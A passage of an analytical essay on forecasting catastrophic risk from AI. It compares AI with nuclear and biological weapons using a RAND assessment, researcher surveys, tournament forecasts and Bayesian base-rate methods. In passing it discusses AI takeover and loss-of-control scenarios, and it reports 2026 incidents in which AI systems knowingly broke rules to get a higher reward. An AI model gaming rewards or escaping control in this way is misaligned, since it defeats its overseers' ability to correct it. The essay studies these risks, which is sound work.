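A sceptic can accept that AI will become very capable and still score it far below nuclear weapons. A nuclear warhead can destroy a city by itself, while AI can do physical harm only through the machines it controls and the people who act on what it tells them. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) consider this a fundamental difference between AI and the other dangers they studied. They compare AI to petrol poured on a fire that people have already started.

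One example from Willis and colleagues is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in its new trading software. The software could lose so much because the firm had let it trade at high speed with real money. Willis and colleagues similarly expect that whether an AI failure in a power grid or stock market became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and interconnected those systems were than on any revolutionary ability of the AI.

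People can therefore limit the most harm an AI could do by limiting what they hand over to it, but they may not. The Soviet Union built a system called the "dead hand", which Rendall and colleagues describe as a precedent for automating decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances about keeping humans involved, but a weaker state that feared a surprise attack might still find automation attractive, and an AI that controlled a state's missiles could do as much harm as the missiles could. Competition could also lead companies to loosen their restrictions.

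Sceptics also point out that defences will improve. AI can find weaknesses in software before attackers do, and biotechnology can produce better vaccines as well as worse diseases. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence would struggle against some of the measures that protect nuclear forces. The tournament's forecasters raised this kind of argument and the standard reply, that an attacker may need to succeed only once. That reply is strongest when one success would be irreversible. If the first attack killed a million people but did not give the AI control, governments would probably do a great deal to prevent another.

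Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, criticise the assumption that a superintelligence would be all-powerful and able to sweep away every obstacle in society. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and call resilience the most neglected defence against its risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by two of them, likewise compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Slower change would give people more time to notice a dangerous system and respond, which would make the worst outcomes less likely. But obstacles that slow an AI down don't necessarily limit how much harm it can eventually do.

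Another argument for a low score is that nobody has described a convincing way for AI to reach every human. The tournament's sceptics thought the logistics would be extremely challenging, and RAND's 2025 study found the same difficulty with isolated communities. This is a serious argument against extinction but a much weaker one against catastrophe, which wouldn't require an AI to find every remote village. Scoring AI far below nuclear weapons requires arguing that it couldn't kill even hundreds of millions of people.

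For AI systems that already exist, that argument is probably correct. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong aims was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

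The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing. Their reasoning still matters because it shows which of the four premises kept the risk low. If the models were safe mostly because they weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, a more capable model could be dangerous even if its training and safeguards were no worse. A low ceiling for the models of July 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the ceiling will stay low for the rest of the century.

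### Surveys of AI researchers

The most direct comparison of AI with a weapon comes from a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, conducted before the release of ChatGPT. They asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots, whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 480 respondents, 36% agreed.

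That is a large minority for such an extreme outcome, but the question's wording makes the result hard to turn into a score. The question set no probability threshold for "plausible". Respondents also had to decide how bad an all-out nuclear war would be, and the estimates described earlier range from 360 million direct deaths to more than 5 billion deaths when famine is included. If a faulty AI launched missiles by mistake, the resulting catastrophe would count as caused by AI decisions, even though the AI had no goals of its own.

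Other surveys asked machine learning researchers for a probability. Willis and colleagues summarise three of them, which asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)":

| Year | Respondents | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 | 2% |
| 2022 | 559 | 5% |

The median is the middle answer, so half of the respondents in 2022 gave 5% or more. If all of that 5% were for extinction, AI would score 9.9 at the 1% cut-off. But extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome, and a respondent might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship that killed few people. The question didn't set a date either, so some of the 5% may apply to later centuries. The 2019 question was slightly different, so the apparent dip is hard to interpret.

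In the larger 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is useful evidence about one premise of the loss-of-control argument, but it isn't an estimate of deaths, because an AI could seek power and fail to get it.

### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of six threats to civilisation, including AI, nuclear war and severe pandemics. According to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the law defined a global catastrophic risk as one of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. It set no minimum number of deaths. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from RAND, and Willis and colleagues published it in 2024. They summarised the three threats as follows:

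| Threat | Worst consequences | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse, destabilises society and may leave humans without power | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Kills hundreds of millions directly and possibly billions indirectly, with ecological damage that could cause extinction | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
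| Severe pandemic | Causes mass death and illness, with economic and social disruption | Strong for more frequent natural pandemics, weak for accidents and engineered diseases |

Only the entry for nuclear war includes numbers of deaths. Willis and colleagues didn't give a figure for AI because they considered the risk deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the danger works, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. The missing figure doesn't mean that they thought AI was less dangerous.

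They were more sceptical about AI taking over the world. They saw no compelling evidence that this could happen within 30 years, and considered its likelihood over a longer period, such as a century, unknowable. They also thought it unclear how losing control of a very capable AI would lead to catastrophe, and described such scenarios as thought exercises among philosophers.

The evidence behind the 30-year judgement is thin, though it is reasonable to ask for a mechanism. Willis and colleagues supported the judgement with an article on AI consciousness and a paper asking whether sudden new abilities in language models are a mirage. Rendall and colleagues explain that an AI can follow a strategy without subjective experience, so consciousness isn't the right test. New abilities can also become dangerous even if they develop gradually. The judgement that the likelihood is unknowable is more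 relevant to a ceiling that covers a century, and it justifies neither a high score nor a low one.

### The tournament's forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more useful for comparing AI with the two weapons because it used similar thresholds for all three. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and participants spent much longer on their answers than survey respondents usually do. They discussed the questions in teams and could win prizes for good explanations.

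Some participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics over short periods. Others were experts in the subjects under discussion. About 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts answered the main questions about AI. These are the median forecasts for 2100, followed by the probability of extinction divided by the probability of catastrophe:

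| Danger | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

Hadshar gives expert medians only for AI, so the table can't show whether the experts saw the same contrast between AI and the weapons.

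The last column is roughly the chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would end in extinction. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They seem to have expected that some people would survive almost any nuclear war or engineered disease, but that an AI catastrophe would have a substantial chance of killing everyone.

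The AI experts thought a catastrophe was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but their ratio was only slightly higher, at 25% compared with 18%. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe than about how bad one might become.

Leaving aside whether forecasters should use opinions like these as scores, the same medians show each group's ceiling by 2100, the worst outcome it considers at least as likely as a given cut-off. At a 1% cut-off, the superforecasters' ceiling for both AI and nuclear war is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, short of extinction, and their ceiling for engineered pathogens is below a tenth. At 0.1%, their ceiling rises to extinction for AI and to at least a tenth of humanity, short of extinction, for engineered pathogens. Their ceiling for nuclear war stays the same, though their median for extinction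 is only just below the cut-off. The AI experts' ceiling for AI is extinction at both cut-offs.

These ratios are only indicative, because the forecaster with the median answer on catastrophe may not be the one with the median answer on extinction. Suppose three forecasters gave these invented answers:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Ben | 2% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
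| Carla | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Median | 2% | 0.1% | 1% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 5%, but the median of the three forecasters' own ratios is 1%. Calculating how large this difference was in the tournament would require the individual answers.

Another weakness of the comparison with engineered pathogens is that forecasters did not refine their answers about them in the same way as their answers in the main tournament. The institute's funders worried that discussing these pathogens could spread dangerous information, so the organisers left them out of the tournament and asked about them once, in a survey afterwards.

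The ratios also change with the date. For AI, the superforecasters' ratio is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. This could reflect a belief that later systems will be more capable of killing everyone. But their ratio for nuclear war also rises, from 0.2% to 1.9%, and nuclear weapons are less likely to change so much. Some of the increase may come from how hard it is to choose between probabilities as small as one in 100,000 and one in a million.

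Hadshar also reports medians for the participants who were best at predicting what others would forecast. The AI ratio was about 5% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 8% among the top fifth of AI experts. Both figures are higher than the 1.9% that superforecasters as a whole gave for nuclear war. But these groups included only 16 superforecasters and five experts, and predicting the views of people one has often talked to may be easier than predicting human extinction.

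The superforecasters' low estimates for AI partly reflected doubts about how soon very capable systems would arrive. In the survey after the tournament, 78 of them estimated the risk on the assumption that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% with that assumption and 0.225% without it. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT. A superforecaster who now expects such systems by 2070 could put the probability of extinction at the 1% cut-off without believing the systems to be any more dangerous than before.

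## Is the score for AI circular?

A forecaster who thinks AI could kill everyone will give it a high score, and the similarity weights will then favour the most dangerous technologies of the past. The resulting base rate looks like a lesson from history, but a critic could say that the forecaster had decided the answer in advance:

1. AI has never caused a catastrophe, so its score depends on judgement.
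2. People make that judgement by imagining the same scenarios that they use to judge how likely a catastrophe is.
3. The base rate changes with the score.
4. The base rate therefore adds nothing independent to what the forecaster already believed.

Published work supports parts of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that existential risk from AI has no reference class, and in their subtitle they criticize speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Freitas-Groff is much more favorable to using base rates but concedes that deciding which past inventions count as threatening is subjective. The resulting estimates of the chance that a threatening invention causes extinction range from 0.61% to 6.33%, although no invention has ever done so.

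The third step follows from the formula for similarity weights. In the invented example from the first section, states gave up only the technology with the highest ceiling, so the estimate for a newcomer rises steeply with its score:

| Newcomer's ceiling score | Estimated chance that states give it up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 84% |

A forecaster who already believed the chance was 42% could give AI a score of 3 and get 42% back, and the estimate would then appear to be supported by three historical cases.

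The other two steps are that judgements of AI's ceiling and of its likelihood use the same scenarios, and that a base rate weighted by the ceiling is therefore uninformative. Neither Freitas-Groff nor Narayanan and Kapoor argue for these steps, which are a reconstruction of how a critic could complete the argument.

"Circular" could also mean several different faults:

- The score includes the outcome that it is supposed to predict.
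- The scorer's forecast influences the score.
- The forecaster uses an argument to set the score, then uses it again to adjust the base rate.
- People restrained a past technology, which reduced the harm that the scorer is measuring.

### The Polity index and civil war

Political scientists have argued for years about a score that partly included the outcome it was used to explain. In *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (2001), Hegre, Gates and colleagues analysed civil wars in 152 countries between 1816 and 1992. They concluded that regimes between democracy and harsh dictatorship were the most prone to civil war, even when they had had time to stabilise after a change of regime.

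This kind of finding relied on Polity, an index that adds up five components to place each country on a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to +10 (most democratic). In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War*, Vreeland (2008) pointed out that the components describing political participation had a category for factional politics, which the coding instructions described as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent". The instructions also said that extreme factionalism might take the form of civil war. Countries in this category got middling values on those components, so a country could end up near the middle of the scale partly because it was violent.

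An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there are 50 democracies and 50 dictatorships, and ten countries in each group are in a civil war. Regime type makes no difference, since a fifth of each group is at war. Coders then move half of the countries at war into a middle category because their politics are violent. All ten countries in the middle category are at war, compared with ten of the other 90, or 11%. The data now show a very strong link between middling regimes and civil war that comes entirely from the coding.

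When Vreeland removed the components that recorded violence, the link between middling regimes and civil war disappeared. He concluded that the original finding reflected a link between political violence and civil war, which is much less surprising.

Goldstone, Bates and colleagues disagreed in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. Their model used conditions in a country to predict civil wars and other political crises two years later. The largest effect was in partial democracies with factional politics, the category that Vreeland distrusted, where the odds of civil war were about 28 times higher than in full dictatorships. In partial democracies without factions, the odds were less than three times higher, and the uncertainty was large enough that there might have been no difference.

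To test his objection, Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of violence and protest to the model. If factionalism had only been a proxy for violence, its effect should have shrunk a lot, but it did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the category captures something besides violence, but weaker evidence that hindsight did not bias the coding. A coder who knows that a country later had a civil war may judge its earlier politics to have been more bitterly divided, and a separate measure of violence would not correct for that.

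*Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* (Krishnarajan, Møller and colleagues, 2016) tested the pattern again with different data. Countries in the middle of a broad index of electoral democracy again had the highest risk of civil war. The same was true for freedom of expression and freedom of association, and neither of those measures includes violence. But only two of seven indicators of clean elections produced the pattern, and those two recorded electoral violence and government intimidation. *Is There More Violence in the Middle?* (Jones and Lupu, 2018) counts more than 100 studies of violence in middling regimes and calls the findings inconclusive.

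Vreeland's correction removed a bad reason for believing that middling regimes are prone to civil war, but they may still be prone to it. Similarly, showing that AI's score is circular removes a bad reason for expecting a catastrophe, but it isn't a reason to think that AI is safe.

### A ceiling that includes the forecast

*Democracy and dictatorship revisited* (Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, 2010) gives a simpler example of the same fault. If someone defines democracy as requiring economic equality, the finding that democracies are more equal is true by definition.

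AI's score is close to circular when a forecaster defines the ceiling with a probability cut-off and then uses that ceiling to predict catastrophe. If a forecaster uses a 1% cut-off and gives AI a score of 8.9, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, they must already believe that the chance of such a catastrophe is at least 1%. A resulting base rate of 0.3% would contradict that belief, while a base rate of 5% would partly reflect it.

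A defender of the score can reply that the most harm a technology could do is a separate question from how likely it is to do it. Nuclear weapons have been capable of enormous harm for decades without causing a catastrophe. For these weapons, the two questions also rely on different evidence. Physicists can estimate how much soot would rise from a burning city independently of diplomats' judgments about the chance of war.

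The reply works best if the ceiling means the harm that would follow if somebody tried to kill as many people as possible. That definition leaves out the chance that anyone would try, which is a large part of the forecast. It suits the harm that AI could do through existing weapons, because a virologist can estimate how many people a pathogen might kill without guessing how many terrorists will get help from a chatbot.

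It works less well for loss of control. An AI that could defeat every attempt to stop it could kill more people, and would also be more likely to cause a catastrophe. Even if the forecaster assumes that the AI is hostile, the same guess about its abilities largely determines both the possible death toll and the likelihood of catastrophe.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about how likely an AI catastrophe was than about how bad one might become. This is some evidence that people can judge likelihood and severity separately.

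A probability cut-off hides this partial agreement. With a 1% cut-off, the two groups' ceilings for AI differ, mostly because they disagree about likelihood. A forecaster could avoid this by scoring how severe a catastrophe would probably be if one occurred. That would still require judgement, but not a forecast of whether the catastrophe will happen.

Circularity is less of a problem when the outcome being predicted is whether governments restrain AI. A 1% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity isn't a forecast of whether governments will give AI up. The two may still be connected, since a forecaster who expects governments to restrain AI has a reason to think a catastrophe less likely. Defining the ceiling as the harm AI could do if nobody restrained it would remove most of that connection.

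### Scorers who already have a view

Even if the definition of the ceiling excludes the forecast, the forecast may still influence the person scoring the ceiling. Psychologists who study tests call a similar problem criterion contamination. Suppose a company tests its job applicants and later asks managers to rate the people it hired. If the managers have seen the test results, they may give better ratings to those who scored well. The test will then seem to predict good work, although it may only have influenced the ratings.

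With AI, the outcome people expect influences the score they give. Someone who expects a disaster may accept every uncertain step in a scenario, such as an AI reaching isolated communities or keeping its own power stations running, while someone who finds the whole subject absurd may doubt every step. Both could sincerely believe they were judging only the ceiling on how destructive AI could be.

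A scorer's view of the outcome can also affect the choice of past cases. Many people compare the arrival of superhuman AI with the arrival of humans, which was very bad for other large animals. About half of the species of megafauna, meaning large animals such as mammoths, became extinct shortly after humans arrived. But humans may seem the obvious comparison partly because they did so much damage. Freitas-Groff therefore also considers other intelligent animals, none of which is known to have caused such extinctions:

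| Which animals count as the intelligent newcomers | Average share of megafauna species lost per newcomer |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% |
| All eight species of great ape | 6.25% |
| All 450 or so species of primate | 0.11% |

A forecaster who used only humans would get a figure about 450 times higher than one who used all primates. There is good reason to treat humans as the closest case, because they are the only animals on the list with anything like general intelligence. But using only humans leaves out the cases in which greater intelligence made little difference. Freitas-Groff quotes Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice.

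Blind scoring would reduce this problem for past technologies. A researcher could describe each technology without naming it, using only what people knew before the outcome. Scorers would then rate its ceiling without knowing whether it had caused harm or governments had given it up. This could work for an obscure industrial chemical, but it would work badly for the atomic bomb, which almost anyone would recognise from the description.

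Hiding the outcome from scorers can't work in the same way for AI, because nobody knows how AI will turn out, but everyone informed enough to score it probably has an opinion about the risk. Dividing the work would help a little. Virologists could estimate the worst pathogen that someone could make with a given set of skills, and a separate team could test whether AI supplies those skills. Neither group would have to judge whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The work can't be divided this way for loss of control, because no specialist has studied a hostile superintelligence.

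It would also be hard to measure how much opinions had influenced the scores. Suppose a survey found that people who think a catastrophe is likely also give AI a high ceiling. Their forecasts may have influenced their scores, but they could also reasonably have based their forecasts partly on how destructive they think AI could be. Somebody with good evidence that AI could kill billions of people should be more worried than somebody who thinks it could kill a few thousand.

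A sceptic who gives AI a low score is open to the same charge of circularity. In the invented example, a score of 1 produces an estimate of 4%, and that score is as much a judgement about events that haven't happened as a score of 4. Using only recorded harm isn't neutral either. In July 1945 nuclear weapons had killed nobody, so this rule would have given them the lowest score a few weeks before they destroyed two cities. Leaving out the ceiling would mean assuming that it doesn't matter.

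This reply shows that both sides have the same problem, but it doesn't make either side's estimate less circular. It does mean that nobody can use the charge of circularity only against high scores.

Both sides can also make their scores impossible to challenge. A forecaster with a high score can answer every practical obstacle by saying that a more intelligent AI would find a way round it. A sceptic can answer every new capability by saying that people will adapt. It helps to ask scorers beforehand what evidence would change their minds. Someone might agree to raise the ceiling for AI's help with biological weapons if novices with AI could complete the laboratory tasks that most of them failed in the 2025 trial. Another might agree to lower it if much better models still made no difference. Scorers would still have to judge how much to change the ceiling, but they would be relying on laboratory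 evidence rather than their fears.

### Using one argument twice

Forecasters seldom treat a base rate as the final answer. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that people use the "outside view" (forecasting from past cases) to shut down discussion. Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should be a starting point, and encourages readers to adjust the estimates using their own intuitions and arguments.

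That is sensible, but it lets forecasters count an argument twice. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AI a modest ceiling and gets a base rate of 1% for catastrophe. The forecaster then reads that an AI could respond to whatever its victims did, decides that this makes AI much more dangerous, and raises its ceiling. The higher ceiling triples the odds, which raises the base rate to about 3%. Later, when adjusting for features that make AI unusual, the forecaster triples the odds again because of the same argument, which raises the estimate to about 8%.

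Freitas-Groff's figures are especially open to double counting. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the effect of newly intelligent species on other species, and uses this class partly because people already worry about AI by comparing it with the rise of humans. The class has a weighted average extinction risk of 6.69% over a 50-year period. The next most heavily weighted class, alleged threats to human existence such as asteroids, supernovas and biological attacks, averages about 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower. A reader who starts from an estimate that relies on the first class, and then raises it because gorillas are at the mercy of humans, has counted the comparison with animals twice.

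Freitas-Groff recommends making adjustments by multiplying the odds. This makes the mistake easier to avoid, because the forecaster has to choose a number for each new argument. The number should be:

probability of the evidence if a catastrophe is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it isn't

Both probabilities should be conditional on the technology's ceiling. If an argument affects the risk only by raising the ceiling, and the score already reflects that increase, the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1 and the estimate stays the same.

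Some evidence should still change the estimate, such as the incidents in 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to get a higher reward. If the ceiling means the harm AI could do if it tried, those incidents barely affect it, but they affect the chance that AI will try something its developers don't want. A forecaster can count them in the adjustment without having already used them in the score.

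Many arguments affect both. An AI that can make long-term plans could kill more people if it were hostile, and would also be better at escaping before anyone noticed. The forecaster has to estimate how much of such an argument the score already includes, which is difficult. Writing down the reasons for the score before looking at the base rate at least prevents the crudest double counting.

### Harm that people prevented

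Scores for past cases can also be circular. Biological weapons look far less dangerous than nuclear ones when judged by recorded deaths, possibly because a 1972 treaty banned them. If so, a score based on recorded deaths partly measures the success of the ban. The comparison would then suggest that governments give up weapons that do little harm, even though the ban may be what kept the harm low.

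This can reverse a forecast. In the invented example, states gave up technology C, which had a ceiling of 4. Suppose they did so early, before it had done much damage, and a scorer who looked only at the damage gave it a 1:

| Newcomer's score | Estimate if C scores 4 | Estimate if C scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 21% |
| 1 | 4% | 42% |

With the correct score for C, states seem much more likely to give up a dangerous newcomer than a harmless one. The wrong score reverses this, making them seem twice as likely to give up the harmless one as the dangerous one.

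Scores based on existing stocks have a milder form of this problem. The world has far fewer nuclear warheads than it had in the 1980s, partly because governments agreed to cut them. A scorer who counted only today's warheads would give nuclear weapons a lower score because of past restraint.

One remedy is to score each past technology by its perceived ceiling, the worst that decision-makers of the time believed it could do. For biological weapons, that means what governments feared before they signed the treaty. Neither later restraint nor the scorer's hindsight can have affected those fears. This method also makes the comparison with AI fairer, because people can only score AI by what they believe now.

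The remedy requires a date for every technology, because nuclear weapons would score differently in 1960 than after the nuclear winter papers of 1983. The scorer must also decide whose beliefs count and how seriously those people took the danger. Compton knew of the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but he reportedly would have stopped at odds above three in a million, so he presumably put the chance far below a 0.1% cut-off.

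Historical records may also be biased. People remember the warnings that came true or led to a treaty, and forget many of the others. If scorers only included technologies with famous warnings, they would probably overestimate how often fear leads to restraint. They would also need to search for forgotten warnings, which is slow but doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI.

### What history can still add

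For restraint, a base rate does add something independent of the forecaster's judgement, contrary to the critic's conclusion. That judgement determines which past cases count most, but the estimate also depends on what governments did in them. A score of 4 produces an estimate of 84% only because states gave up C. If they had kept it, the estimate would be zero whatever the new technology's score, and if they had given up all three technologies, it would be 100%.

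A forecaster can therefore defend a claim such as "if AI's ceiling is 4, the past cases imply an 84% chance that states will give it up". A sceptic who scores AI at 1 can accept that claim without accepting a score of 4. The argument is circular only if the forecaster drops the "if" and presents the 84% as a historical finding about AI.

Cheibub and colleagues handled an uncertain score similarly when they classified political regimes. The same party had won all eight multi-party elections in Botswana since independence in 1966, and nobody could tell whether it would give up power if it lost. They coded Botswana as a dictatorship by a fixed rule, but marked the code as a possible mistake so that other researchers could change it or leave the country out. A forecaster could likewise mark AI's ceiling as uncertain and publish the estimate for each plausible score.

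The critic's objection is much stronger for catastrophes. There are no past catastrophes to count, so the weighted average is zero whether AI scores 1 or 4. A forecaster who gets a higher estimate for the higher score must therefore have assumed how the chance of a catastrophe increases with the score. Past cases can show that some assumed chances are too high, since a technology with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would almost certainly have caused one by now. But they can't show how much more likely a catastrophe is at a score of 4 than at a score of 1.

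## How the score changes the base rate of catastrophe

Because no technology has killed a tenth of humanity, any estimate of the base rate above zero depends on an assumption about events that haven't happened. Under one common assumption, giving AI a higher score for how destructive it could be raises the estimate, but only because it leaves fewer past cases to count.

### Adding half an extinction

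In 2023 Freitas-Groff estimated how likely a threatening invention is to cause human extinction. The calculation starts from a prior, which describes beliefs about an unknown probability before looking at the data. Freitas-Groff chose the Jeffreys prior. For yes-or-no outcomes, it gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1 than to those in the middle, and its average is 1/2.

Using this prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary case to the record and counting it as half an extinction and half a survival:

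estimate = (extinctions + 1/2) ÷ (cases + 1)

With n past cases and no extinctions, this becomes 1/(2 + 2n).

Statisticians often call the Jeffreys prior objective. *A Bayesian test for excess zeros in a zero-inflated power series distribution* (2008) explains that, on average, it lets the data change beliefs as much as possible. The choice of prior often makes little difference when there are plenty of events. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025), for example, reports similar results from the Jeffreys prior and from a uniform prior, which treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. But with no extinctions in the record, the estimate is above zero only because the Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary extinction.

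To find the cases, Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that could feature in a story about something like extinction. One estimate counted every such invention separately. Another counted broad categories, so that an invention and the later one that made it obsolete were a single case. For a third, Freitas-Groff worked out what share of today's emerging technologies plausibly threaten extinction and used it to estimate how many past technologies would have seemed threatening. Working backwards through the formula gives the number of cases behind each estimate:

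| Method of counting | Implied cases | Chance of extinction within ten years of the invention | "99th percentile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every threatening invention | 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Categories of invention | 10 | 4.5% | 36.9% |
| Number inferred from emerging technologies | 7.5 | 5.9% | 46.1% |

All three estimates cover the same history, which includes no extinctions. The highest is 11 times the lowest only because Freitas-Groff counted the inventions differently for each.

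The "99th percentile" figures come from the formula 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which gives the extinction rate at which a run of n harmless inventions would have only a 1% chance of happening. This is a reasonable test of which rates the record makes hard to believe, but the result isn't a percentile of anyone's beliefs, so the label is easy to misread. With ten cases, the formula gives 37%, while someone who started from the Jeffreys prior would be 99% sure that the rate was below about 28%.

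Freitas-Groff's estimates for the first 50 years after an invention are slightly higher than those for the first 10. For categories of invention, the figure rises from 4.5% to 5.0%. This rise comes from a smaller sample, not from the extra 40 years in which something could go wrong. The formula has no term for time, and the higher figure implies nine cases instead of ten, presumably because one category is less than 50 years old.

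Freitas-Groff seems right to suggest treating the estimates as a rough upper bound, because they start from even odds and leave out other evidence, such as the hundreds of thousands of years humans have already survived.

### Why a high score raises the estimate

Suppose a forecaster has a list of 22 technologies, in which nuclear and biological weapons have very high destructive ceilings and the other 20 have much lower ones. If the forecaster gives AI a high score and compares it only with the two weapons, the Jeffreys prior gives a 1/6 chance of extinction, or about 17%. If the forecaster gives AI a low score and compares it with the other 20, the estimate is 1/42, or 2.4%. With 100 technologies in the comparison, it would be 1/202.

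The high score makes extinction look seven times as likely, but neither nuclear nor biological weapons has caused an extinction, so each counts as evidence of safety and lowers the estimate. If a forecaster left out biological weapons as too different from AI, the estimate would rise from 1/6 to 1/4. A forecaster who thought AI was unlike any earlier technology would have no cases left, and would conclude that it had a 50% chance of killing everyone.

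Similarity weights have the same effect more gradually, since a technology with a weight of 0.1 counts as a tenth of a case.

Other priors give different answers. The uniform prior leads to Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary extinction and one imaginary survival. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* discusses Haldane's alternative, which assigns some probability to the event never happening. If the forecaster starts 50% sure that no technology of this kind can cause extinction, and otherwise uses a uniform prior, the chance that the next one does after n survivals is 1/(n + 2)².

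| Past cases, none with an extinction | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior | Haldane's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 20 | 1/42 | 1/22 | 1/484 |
| 100 | 1/202 | 1/102 | 1/10,404 |

Raising AI's score cuts the comparison from 20 cases to two. This multiplies the estimated base rate of catastrophe by 7 with the Jeffreys prior, 5.5 with the uniform prior and 30 with Haldane's rule. All three calculations use the same history, so both the estimate and the effect of the score depend mostly on the prior.

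Haldane's rule seems better suited to a long list of ordinary inventions, since many of them probably couldn't cause extinction. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Jeffreys himself suggested reserving some probability for the extreme values, "never" and "always". This is harder to justify for technologies with very high ceilings, because a forecaster who gives AI the top score has already decided that extinction is possible. Using Haldane's rule for the 20 technologies and the Jeffreys prior for the two weapons would be reasonable, but it would give estimates of 1/484 and 1/6, which differ by a factor of about 80 entirely because of the forecaster's assumptions.

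### What a regression would find

A statistician might hope to avoid these choices by measuring the effect of the ceiling directly. The usual tool for yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression, which in this case would fit the equation:

log(odds of extinction) = a + b × ceiling score

The number b is the effect of the ceiling. Fitting the model means finding the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If no technology on the list caused extinction, the best fit is a probability of zero for all of them, so a falls without limit. Once a is low enough, any value of b fits the record almost perfectly, whether it is large and positive, zero, or negative.

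Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, illustrate a milder version of the problem with basketball. The Philadelphia 76ers lost their first 17 games of the 2014–2015 season, so the regression estimated their strength as minus infinity. The software gave no warning and reported a strength of −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97, which a careless reader could take to mean that there was no evidence that the 76ers were worse than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. The regression could still compare most of the teams because others had won games, but a list of technologies with no extinctions contains nothing equivalent to a win.

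Kosmidis and Firth prove that adding the Jeffreys prior to the regression always produces finite estimates but pulls the predicted probabilities towards 1/2. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, show how this happens with only two groups, where the prior adds half a case to each of the four combinations of group and outcome. In their example, 5 of 100 people in one group and 1 of 5 in the other had the event. The prior raised the predicted probability from 5% to 5.44% in the large group and from 20% to 25% in the small one.

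With the list of 22 technologies, this method gives the same 1/6 for the two weapons and 1/42 for the rest as before, so the software would report that a high ceiling multiplies the odds of extinction by about eight. This apparent effect depends only on the sizes of the groups. If the list had instead contained 20 technologies with high ceilings and two with low ones, the software would have reported that a high ceiling makes extinction much less likely.

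Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections that make the average prediction equal to the share of cases in which the event happened. This works well for rare events, but if an event has never happened, that share is zero, so every corrected prediction is zero too.

### Using less extreme disasters

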